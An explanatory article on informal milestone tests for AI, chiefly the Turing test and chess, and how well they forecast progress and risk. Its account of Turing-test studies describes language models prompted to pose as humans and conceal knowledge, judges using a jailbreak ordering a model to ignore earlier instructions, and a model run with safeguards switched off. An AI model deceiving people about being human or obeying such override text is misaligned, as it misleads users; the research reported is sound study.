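# Informal Milestone Tests for AI and How Well They Predicted Progress and Risk

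## What milestone tests are and how to judge their record

A milestone test is a task that someone proposes as the sign that artificial intelligence (AI) has reached some important level. Most can be stated in a sentence or two. Examples include holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from one with a person, beating the world chess champion, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and doing the jobs that people do for pay. Researchers, engineers and journalists have proposed such tests since 1950, and others have based forecasts, bets, contracts and safety rules on them.

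The tests exist because people could not agree on what intelligence is. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered whether machines can think but declined to define "think". He wrote that if the word's meaning depended on how people commonly use it, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when one player was a machine as when both were people.

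Definitions of intelligence have multiplied since. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy of them. The psychologist Edwin Boring held that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it "the ability to solve hard problems". From the features that recurred, Legg and Hutter arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also put into mathematical form. That definition works well enough for theoretical work, but anyone judging a particular machine still has to decide which goals to set and how many environments make a wide range. Choosing a specific task as the test settles both questions, which is most of its appeal.

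### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any kind of operation. The researcher Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition requires some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. Gubrud's definition concerns the work a system can take over, while the book's is largely about learning, so a machine might meet one definition years before the other.

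No agreed test for AGI exists under either reading. The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, wrote in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." It was responding to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had declared that month, without naming any test or definition, that AGI had arrived.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so two laboratories that run it on the same system in the same way should get about the same score. A milestone test usually has neither fixed tasks nor a scoring rule. It becomes a goalpost once people use it to argue, forecast, invest or make rules. Chess is an early example. In 1958 it was a research problem with great promise. By 1976 the statistician I. J. Good was using it to judge how close machine ultra-intelligence was, writing that a program of grandmaster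 strength would bring the world "within an ace of" it.

### The main tests

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, listed four candidate tests for AGI in MIRI's *What is AGI?* He put them in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty: the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot college student test and the employment test. He leaned towards the employment test as a working definition of AGI, but expected to pick a new one within twenty years. The table adds two other influential tests: chess, which predates his list, and the Nobel-discovery test, which came later.

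| Test | Proposer and year | Criterion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Alan Turing, 1950 | In conversation, judges cannot reliably tell the machine from a person | Passed in short text chats |
| Chess | Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, 1958 | Play as well as the best human players | Passed in 1997 |
| Employment test | Nils Nilsson, 2005 | Be able to do the jobs that people do for pay | Not met in full; AI does many paid tasks |
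| Coffee test | Steve Wozniak, 2007 | Enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee | Partly met, in demonstrations |
| Robot college student test | Ben Goertzel, 2012 | Enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn the degree | Not met as stated; AI passes many of the exams |
| Nobel-discovery test | Hiroaki Kitano, 2016 | Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Open; AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize |

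Several entries in the last column are open to dispute, and the employment row is the least certain. OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, GDPval, is directly relevant to that row, but EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that the company had published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026.

Many more tests have been proposed. Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* presents this prediction alongside the coffee test. The AGI Society also includes a list of ten tasks by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

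### The assumption behind them

All these tests rest on the premise that some tasks are so hard, or draw on so many abilities at once, that only a generally intelligent machine could do them. A machine that does one must therefore be generally intelligent. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) applied this reasoning to the coffee-making test, in which the robot has to see, move, plan, handle unfamiliar objects and talk to the householder, all in pursuit of one goal. The researchers thought the test would be very hard to cheat, because the only economical way to build such a robot would be to give it general learning skills, which it could also use for any similar chore.

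A little probability shows what the inference needs. Call a machine general if it has the wide abilities in question and narrow if it does not. A pass should change the odds that a machine is general as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a general machine passes ÷ chance that a narrow machine passes)

Suppose a general machine would pass a test 90% of the time and a narrow one only 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the machine is general by 90, so the test is excellent. The test is weaker if general machines pass less often or narrow ones pass more often.

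**A narrow method does the task.** If engineers find a shortcut that lets narrow machines pass six times in ten, the same pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Newell and his co-authors saw the danger in 1958. They thought a good chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, but they allowed that there might be a trick, something that stood to human thought as the wheel stands to the leg. They saw no such trick coming. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, it did so by methods that, as Adams and colleagues point out, nobody could carry over to another problem without substantial reprogramming. (The habit of striking a task off the list of signs of intelligence once a machine can do it has its own name, the AI effect.)

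Muehlhauser's second example was driving. He wrote for MIRI that if he had worked on AI in the 1960s, he might well have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, since it must act alone, at speed, in the real world. But Google made the problem easier by mapping the roads in great detail beforehand.

A longer list of tasks does not by itself prevent shortcuts. Adams and colleagues worried that a system could pass with a "big switch statement", a simple harness that identifies each task and hands it to a separate program built only for that task. They proposed drawing the setting from a broad class (any preschool, say, rather than one chosen in advance) and favouring tasks that require learning. This rules out the crudest shortcuts, provided the testers keep the setting secret. Their argument that the coffee test resists shortcuts is weaker because it depends on cost. They conceded that a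 robot could carry a database of every coffee maker on sale, and argued only that programming the movements for every kitchen would be too expensive. That cost could fall, which would make the shortcut practical.

**A general system fails for some side reason.** Suppose a machine reasons, plans and learns as well as any adult but has poor grippers, so it passes the coffee test only one time in five. Narrow machines still fail 99 times in 100. A failure then multiplies the odds that the machine is general by 0.8 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.8, which hardly changes them, because the poor grippers hide the machine's other abilities. Whether physical ability should count depends on how generality is defined. DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework of 2023, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, treats physical ability as adding to a system's generality but not as a requirement.

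Purely digital systems can also fail a test for side reasons. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may be too slow, may be disinclined to do what the task demands, or may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The testing set-up can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Humans would fail some tests of general intelligence too. Muehlhauser suggested making the employment test concrete with a vocational exam for each of a long list of jobs, then remarked that probably no single human could pass them all. Every human is generally intelligent by the usual standard, so failing some of these exams would not show that a machine was narrow.

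Both failures come from applying assumptions about people to machines. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, observes that human tests assume the test taker shares the basic features of human intelligence. A person who plays grandmaster chess can almost certainly also read a map and order lunch, and a person who cannot open a coffee tin probably has wider difficulties. Neither inference is safe for a machine without checking.

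### Three records

A milestone test can go wrong in more than one way, so it makes more sense to judge each test on three records than to call it simply good or bad. The arrival record is whether machines passed the test about when people had forecast. The indicator record is whether passing came with the wider abilities the test was supposed to show. The warning record is whether the test, passed or failed, gave useful notice of a danger.

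An invented example shows how they differ. In 1990 an engineer proposes that AI will have reached human level when a machine can plan a wedding for a hundred guests. Experts expect this in 2030, and a machine does it in 2018. The arrival record is poor because the experts were wrong by twelve years. The indicator record is also poor, because the machine was trained only on a million wedding files and can't plan a funeral. Meanwhile, in learning to deal with caterers, machines of this kind had become good at writing letters in other people's names, and by 2016 fraudsters were using them to do so. Anyone relying on the test to warn them of this risk would have been warned two years too late. If the experts had predicted 2018, the arrival record would have been perfect, but the machine would have been just as narrow and the fraud would still have begun by 2016.

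### What vagueness does to the records

An informal test has no fixed judges, no time limit and no pass mark, and each of the three records suffers for it.

Forecasts of when a test will be passed are hard to judge because the date depends on who picks the rules. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) stresses that Turing's own paper contains several variants of his game, so a forecast about "the Turing test" may concern one version and the announced pass another. Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 from 1990 for a program that passed, yet in 2013 the exact conditions for that prize were still unwritten, and the organisers meant to set them only after a program had won a smaller prize. MIRI's list could give only the likely outline, which was to fool half the judges over thirty minutes of free conversation with sound and pictures. Minsky's 1970 list is even less exact. It includes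 telling a joke, which a program that prints a stored pun has, in a sense, done.

A loose test is hard to judge as an indicator because it leaves unclear what passed. The testers may have prepared the room, helped the machine at a hard moment, or counted only the best of twenty attempts. It may also be unclear which machine deserves the credit. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra, the model people were then calling AGI, formalised and checked it. The AGI Society warned against crediting one system with what several had done together.

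Vague tests do the most practical harm when they are used as warnings. If a precaution takes effect when machines pass a test, everyone needs to be able to see when they have passed. Nilsson first required that programs be able to perform the jobs people ordinarily do, but later in the same proposal required only the capability to automate those jobs, whether or not anyone did so. If a government tied a rule to his test, one party could apply the first version and another the second, and they could disagree by years about when the rule took effect.

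Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for more exact testing. Testers give a system private tasks that it cannot have seen in training, have an outside party audit the tasks and results, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They then plot the system's performance against the adults' on ten mental abilities, from perception to social understanding. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a similar approach, using tests that psychologists give people to produce a single score from 0 to 100%, which is directly open to Davis's objection. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that several of their ten abilities, including attention and learning, still lack good tests, and that no such profile replaces trying a system on the actual work.

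The AI researcher Andrew Ng, by contrast, argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* against fixing the test questions in advance. His reason is that developers end up tuning their systems to any such set, at least indirectly, whereas they have nothing to tune to if a judge may ask anything. On that view, the looseness of Turing's game is partly a strength. But organisers can leave judges free to choose their questions and still fix the number of judges, the hours allowed and the pass mark before testing begins.

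## The Turing test

Turing specified who plays his game, what each player tries to do and how they communicate. He set no number of judges and no pass mark, and he mentioned a time limit only in a forecast. Experimenters have made different choices on these points, and much of the disagreement over whether a machine has passed comes from those differences.

### The game and the two forecasts

In his 1950 paper, Turing started with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and sends them questions, ideally by teleprinter, so that no voice or handwriting gives them away. The man tries to make the interrogator decide wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. At the end, the interrogator says which one is the man. Turing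 then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

Scholars still disagree about whether Turing wanted the machine to pose as a woman or simply as a human being. Nearly all experimenters have had it pose as a human being. In the three-party Turing test, a judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time, both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the judge decides which one is the human. In the two-party test, which Turing sketched later, the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine.

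The judge may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a chess move. The player declines to write the sonnet, takes about half a minute to add the numbers and is off by 100. Later in the paper, Turing wrote that a machine would reveal itself if its arithmetic were perfect, so a sensible programmer would have it make mistakes.

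Turing also forecast that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He sounded far more cautious in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, where he proposed the two-party test, with a jury whose members were not experts on machines. When the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, Turing replied "at least 100 years", as quoted in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025).

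The forecasts are compatible because they concern different achievements. The 1950 forecast was about a machine that could fool ordinary people three times in ten during a short chat, while the 1952 remark was about one that could withstand any question.

The 70% figure was Turing's prediction of how far machines would have got by 2000, but journalists and contest organisers have often treated it as a pass mark, so that a machine passes once it fools 30% of judges. Turing's criterion was a comparison between two games. The machine succeeds if interrogators are wrong as often with it as they are with a man posing as a woman. Temtsin and colleagues ran the man-and-woman game with 37 interrogators, and 16 of them (43%) identified the man correctly, which is statistically no different from guessing. This puts Turing's criterion at about 50% in a three-party test, where judges correctly identify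 a machine that fools only 30% of them more than twice as often as they mistake it for the human.

### Objections and replies

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) cite a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterclaims in the debate over the test. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known objection in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols, and he looks up which strings to send back. The rules are so good that his replies read like those of a native speaker. The room would pass a Turing test in Chinese, yet Searle would not understand the conversation. He argues that a computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so it would not understand either.

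The usual answer to Searle is that he is only one part of the room, and that the whole room, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still know no Chinese. His critics say his head might then contain a second understanding that he is unaware of, which no experiment could settle. Turing had answered a similar objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who wanted a machine to feel the emotions in what it wrote. Turing said that nobody can check this in other people either, and that we politely assume they think.

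Searle's Chinese room objection has little bearing on how well the Turing test predicted progress and risk. He assumes that the room can converse as well as a Chinese speaker and denies only that it understands Chinese. Researchers can assess what a machine can do without settling whether it understands.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine with the intelligence of a toaster could pass the Turing test. Two people can type only a finite number of things in a test of fixed length, so in principle a team could write out every possible conversation and keep those in which one side's replies are sensible. The machine would store these conversations. Each time the judge typed a line, it would find a stored conversation that began the same way as the current one and send the next line, without working anything out.

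Nobody could build Block's machine, which would need a stored reply for every sensible conversation. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, which gives around 2^1000, or 10^301, sensible conversations of 1,000 characters (about 200 words). The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that passes must therefore produce its answers by some far more compact method. Block knew this, and concluded only that passing cannot be the definition of intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber later used the same fact to defend the test. He argued that a pass is not logical proof of intelligence but can be very strong statistical evidence, given how large the alternative would have to be. His defence needs a long test with unpredictable questions, because a modest stock of ready-made replies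 can go some way in a short chat on predictable topics.

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the test is too hard because only something that had lived a human life could pass it. A judge could ask how well "Flugly" would suit a glamorous film star as a name, and how well it would suit a teddy bear. People who grew up with English give similar answers without being able to explain them, because they draw on a lifetime of associations. An intelligent machine with a different history would fail. French compared the test to a test of flight devised by islanders who had only ever seen seagulls, which no helicopter could pass.

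In 2012 French conceded that huge stores of recorded human experience might one day let a computer answer such questions, and that is roughly what happened. Large language models are programs trained to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text, including millions of descriptions of being in love or standing in the wind. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective a judge could ask.

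Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), objected to the test as a goal for research. They argued that engineers learned to fly once they stopped copying birds, and that AI researchers would likewise do better to build useful machines than artificial people. They also thought it a poor experiment, because a machine passes when judges find no difference between it and a human, and inattentive judges would produce the same result. The harm to research was probably small, because by the 1990s very few researchers were trying to pass the test. The machines that eventually passed came out of work on general-purpose language models. Hayes and Ford's objection may apply better to how people talk about AI. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), an article in *Science* in August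 argued that the test's focus on human likeness still shapes discussion of AGI and superintelligence.

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The Loebner Prize, a contest funded by Hugh Loebner, ran from 1991 to 2019. In the first contests, judges could discuss only one topic with each program, chosen by the program's author. They ranked the contestants by how human they seemed, and the best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. From 1994 there was also a silver medal, worth $25,000, for a program that convinced half the jury, and a gold medal worth $100,000. Temtsin and colleagues recount that a program at first had only to pass the Turing test to win the grand prize. After some entrants improved at the game without showing any sign of thought, they write, the organisers began to require a "total" Turing test, which calls for a robot body as well as conversation. This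 change, made before any program had passed, is an example of the AI effect.

Nobody ever won the contest's silver or gold prize. It adopted the three-party format in 2004. Rob Wortham, whose society hosted the event from 2014, told Biever (2023), in *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail*, that it ended because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

Shieber criticized the contest as early as 1994, in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. He argued that restricting the topic removed the main strength of Turing's game, the freedom to ask about anything. The first winner, a program called PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so a reply that made no sense could count as whimsy. Some judges mistook a woman who answered questions about Shakespeare for a machine because she knew so much. Shieber also thought that a prize for a goal far out of reach rewards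 the wrong work. He suggested that a yearly prize for human flight in the Renaissance would have gone to the people with the best springs on their shoes.

The contest's record mostly supports his view. Over nearly thirty years, the entrants got better at changing the subject and deflecting questions, but none of them led to the language models that later did well. The contest did regularly show that the test remained unpassed, which is useful information for a milestone test.

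In 2014 the University of Reading held a separate competition for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death and announced that a chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had passed. It had convinced ten of thirty judges, or 33%, that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers had misread Turing's 1950 forecast as a pass mark. The chatbot's developers had also given it the persona of a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues repeat the philosopher Jack Copeland's criticism that judges may have forgiven such a boy his clumsy English and his ignorance. The announcement therefore depended partly on a persona that lowered expectations, and personas became central to the test again ten years later.

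### One score and three pass marks

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began running two-party tests online in 2023. The tests included ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. In the 2023 trials, ELIZA did better than all four versions of GPT-3.5 they tried.

For the next round, in 2024, the team had the language models play a character who was young and terse, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and did not take the game very seriously. Judges talked to one partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and actual humans in 67%. GPT-4 therefore passed if the bar is 50%, but not if the bar is the rate for actual humans.

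| Bar | Where the bar comes from | ELIZA (22%) | GPT-3.5 (50%) | GPT-4 (54%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Turing's forecast, misread as a pass mark | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 50% | A judge who tosses a coin | Fails | Just reaches it | Passes |
| 67% | How often judges took real humans for human | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The researchers used the 50% bar and reported a pass. That bar is weak in the two-party test because a judge who calls everyone human passes every machine, and a suspicious judge passes almost none, however well they play. Comparing the machine's pass rate with the rate for real people accounts for these habits, because the same judges assess both. It is also closer to the comparison Turing asked for. GPT-4 fell 13 points short of the human rate.

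If half the partners are human and half are GPT-4, judges identify 67% of the humans and 46% of the machines, so they are right 56.5% of the time. For ELIZA the figure is 72.5%. Judges were therefore only a little better than guessing at telling GPT-4 from a person. Their 56.5% accuracy is also well under the 70% that Turing forecast for 2000, so machines had met his forecast by 2024, at least in the easier two-party game.

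### The three-party test

A judge who sees a human and a machine side by side can compare them directly and knows that exactly one is human, so a general tendency to answer "human" cannot help the machine. In this format, judges correctly identified earlier language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen tested newer models this way in early 2025 and published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026.

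The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge had a split screen with one conversation on each side, could send messages of up to 300 characters, and had five minutes before naming the human. The machines delayed their replies by a time that depended on message length. The researchers kept 1,023 games, which typically lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

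Every game includes one human witness, so a machine's pass rate here is the share of games in which the judge chose it over the person. The table also includes a third study, described below, which had a fifteen-minute limit.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | 15 minutes (Prolific) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
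| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Judges who click at random would give a model a 50% win rate, so a pass at that level can be misleading, as Hayes and Ford pointed out. The study included ELIZA to rule this out, and judges picked the human over ELIZA far more often than chance would explain. The pass for Meta's Llama model is still weaker than GPT-4.5's. Among undergraduates, Llama won 49 of 108 games, which does not differ significantly from half, but a sample of that size could not exclude a true rate of about 36%. GPT-4.5 beat the human significantly more often than chance in both groups.

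Because five minutes might have been too short for judges to identify the machine, the researchers repeated the study with 205 new Prolific participants, a fifteen-minute limit and no way to end a game early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages but did no better, choosing GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%. The result for GPT-5 was only marginally above chance, but judges clearly could not pick out the human.

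Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which raises a question about what counts as passing. If the aim is to be indistinguishable from a person, a machine chosen that often falls short, because a judge who reversed every verdict would be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so in a contest between two real people, one would often win more than half the time. They add that judges can only compare each witness with their own ideas of a human and of an AI, and a machine can match their idea of a human, or differ from their idea of an AI, more than a real person does.

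### What the persona prompt changes, and what judges looked for

Every language model in the study received a prompt, or set of instructions. The basic version told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules, recent news and local information, such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses. The persona version also told the model to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Adding this persona raised GPT-4.5's pass rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%.

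The models could play the persona but did not work out for themselves that they should. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that they may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The researchers had chosen this persona and these two models from a trial of five prompts and seven models. They then tested the choice on new participants, so luck in the trial does not explain the results. But the researchers deserve part of the credit for the pass because they did the searching.

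Critics regard the persona as a trick. Temtsin and colleagues noted that the 2024 persona closely resembled Eugene Goostman, and suggested that the prompt, as a piece of social engineering, might explain the pass. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, that a language model without any fails at once by saying that it is an AI, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model instead of prompting for it. They also argue that tricks alone cannot pass the three-party test, where a machine has to seem more human than half the real people it meets. ELIZA gives a rough idea of how far tricks can go. It understands nothing, yet it beat a real person in 23% of games, partly because judges thought that no AI would be so rude or sarcastic. That is a considerable share, but far below the 73% reached with the persona. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that nobody told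 the human witnesses to act like a slangy nineteen-year-old, and that the witnesses might have done better if someone had.

Turing expected judges to ask about poetry, arithmetic and chess, but only 12% of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning. In 61% of games the judge made small talk, for example about the witness's day or job, and in 50% the judge probed opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Some judges asked whether the witness was human (19%). When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language (27%) or how the exchange flowed (23%), and many said they could just tell.

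The tactics that worked best were rarely used. Judges did well when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message written to make a model drop its instructions, such as an order to ignore all earlier ones. This may only mean that skilful judges used these tactics. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it did not know something any AI should know. To pass, a machine must therefore hide some of its general knowledge, and Turing made the same point about its skill at arithmetic.

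Neither judges' knowledge of language models nor how often they used them predicted accuracy in any of the three studies. The undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific judges, perhaps because they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots and slang. Even so, most of them chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human.

### Stricter and broader tests

Temtsin and colleagues objected that earlier experimenters had not followed Turing's instructions, and ran a test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand that followed them more closely. A judge sat alone in a room with two laptops, one connected to a human and the other to GPT-4-Turbo, and had no time limit. The researchers excluded anyone with expertise in AI and anyone who knew another player. They also ran the man-and-woman game for comparison, with 37 trials of each game. All but one judge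 (97%) identified the computer, compared with only 43% who chose correctly in the man-and-woman game, so GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin.

Temtsin and colleagues concluded that claims of a pass were unsupported, but they showed only that one model with one prompt could not pass. The prompt is a more likely explanation for the failure than the length of the games. It told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors, an odd mixture very different from the slangy persona. The model was also older than GPT-4.5. Judges took about fourteen minutes on average with the computer, and only four of the 74 games finished within five, but the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. The later fifteen-minute study with GPT-5 also found that extra time did not help the judges. Temtsin and colleagues acknowledged that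 rapid progress would make regular retesting necessary.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended the Turing test beyond conversation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. The paper circulated as a preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, before appearing in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. The team collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning a picture, giving a word associated with another word, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour of an image, listing objects in it, and moving the eyes across it. The study comprised 72,191 trials and used 1,916 human judges, who saw one answer at a time and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

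To score each task, Zhang and colleagues averaged the share of human answers that judges called human and the share of machine answers that they called machine, the same calculation that gave 56.5% for GPT-4 above. The score would be 50% if the machine imitated people perfectly and 100% if judges identified every answer correctly. It was 57% for captions, 53% for word association, 57% for conversation, and between 56.5% and 58% for the vision tasks. Judges did slightly better than chance across six quite different tasks.

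These judges only read or looked. When the team ran a live three-party version on a phone app, in which the judge asked the questions, judges identified GPT-3.5 Turbo every time. The researchers give several reasons. Judges asked about family and feelings, or about technical subjects that few people know. The model sometimes refused a question and mentioned that it was an AI. Its typing speed and message length also differed from those of people on phones. When the team used a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards switched off, 28 judges made some mistakes in conversations of up to eight exchanges, but they improved as the conversations went on. Jones and Bergen found no such general benefit from more time with their stronger models, so longer conversations may have helped judges only while the machines were weak.

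The same study found that machine answers can differ detectably from human ones even when human judges miss the difference. Simple classifiers, which sort answers by their statistical features, beat the judges at captions and, by a wide margin, at word association. This is close to what French predicted in 1990. Human associations do differ from a machine's, even when the machine has read a great deal of human writing, but a person reading a single word cannot see the difference, while a program that has seen thousands can. In conversation, however, the classifiers did slightly worse than people when tested on a system that was not in their training data. Thirty-three AI experts were better than other judges at recognising machine answers, whereas Jones and Bergen found that knowledge of language models made no difference. The likely reason is that Jones and Bergen asked ordinary participants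 to rate their own familiarity and did not recruit specialists.

Companies have begun to announce their own passes. 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that the San Francisco company Tavus held one-minute video calls between 54 people and its new model, Griffin-Lite. Twenty-six of them, or 48%, thought they were talking to a person, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system. Tavus called this the first pass of a "video Turing test". The improvement is large, but Tavus ran the two-party test itself, and we cannot tell whether Griffin-Lite matched people without knowing how often the same participants would have judged a real caller to be human. Tavus has given only a few trusted testers access to the model because it is so easy to mistake for a person. EU law requires such systems to identify themselves.

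### The arrival and indicator records

Turing's forecast for 2000 was too early. Around 2005 a Loebner entrant still could not answer whether a nose is between the mouth and the eyes. If the 2014 competition is accepted, the forecast came true fourteen years late. Going by the better-controlled evidence, GPT-4's two-party result in 2024 and the three-party results of 2025, it came true about 25 years late. Turing also underestimated the storage needed. He allowed a billion binary digits, but the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6,500 times that at the usual sixteen bits each.

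His 1952 remark erred in the other direction, if the fifteen-minute test counts as the game he had in mind. Judges could ask anything, were not experts, and did no better than chance, about 27 years before the earliest date he gave. But "no questions barred" could also describe an examination lasting hours, by specialists who have practised and have a financial stake in the result. Jones and Bergen list testing under those conditions as future work. Either way, the record of predicting when the Turing test would be passed is poor, and it also depends on the version of the test, as forecasters and people who bet on it have found.

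Turing also expected that by 2000 educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Passing the test has not brought this about. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people can.

How well the Turing test worked as an indicator depends on what a pass was supposed to show. Turing wanted a machine that could imitate people in almost any field of human endeavour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought no machine could pass fairly without many other intelligent abilities. The models that have passed do have wide abilities, which counts in the test's favour. However, Zhang and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a system imitated people and how well it did on standard measures. GIT, for example, scored higher than BLIP on the usual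 measures of caption quality, but judges found BLIP's captions more human.

Under the odds rule, a win multiplies the odds that a machine is general by the rate at which general machines win divided by the rate at which narrow ones do. ELIZA, which beat the human in 23% of games, can serve as the narrow machine. If general machines won as often as GPT-4.5 did with its persona, one win would multiply the odds by 73 ÷ 23, or about 3.2. Using GPT-4.5's win rate without the persona, the figure is 36 ÷ 23, or about 1.6. Using GPT-4o's rate without a persona, it is 21 ÷ 23, or about 0.9, so a win would count very slightly against the machine being general. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and abilities in both conditions, and only its instructions on how to behave differed.

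## Chess, Go, word puzzles and ARC

Whether a machine has passed the Turing test depends on the judges, the time limit and the instructions. Games and puzzles leave less room for dispute because they have winners or right answers. Machines have now beaten the best people at chess and Go, and have solved nearly all the puzzles in two sets designed to be easy for people and hard for computers.

### Chess

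In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that machines could already think, learn and create. Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reproduces much of the lecture, which Simon wrote with Allen Newell and published in 1958. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

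Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few. He, Newell and Shaw had written a program that found proofs in logic. Another program played a fair game of checkers, several could play rudimentary chess, and a computer at the University of Illinois had composed music that a judge he trusted found interesting. He was projecting from programs that could do a little of each task to programs that would match the best people.

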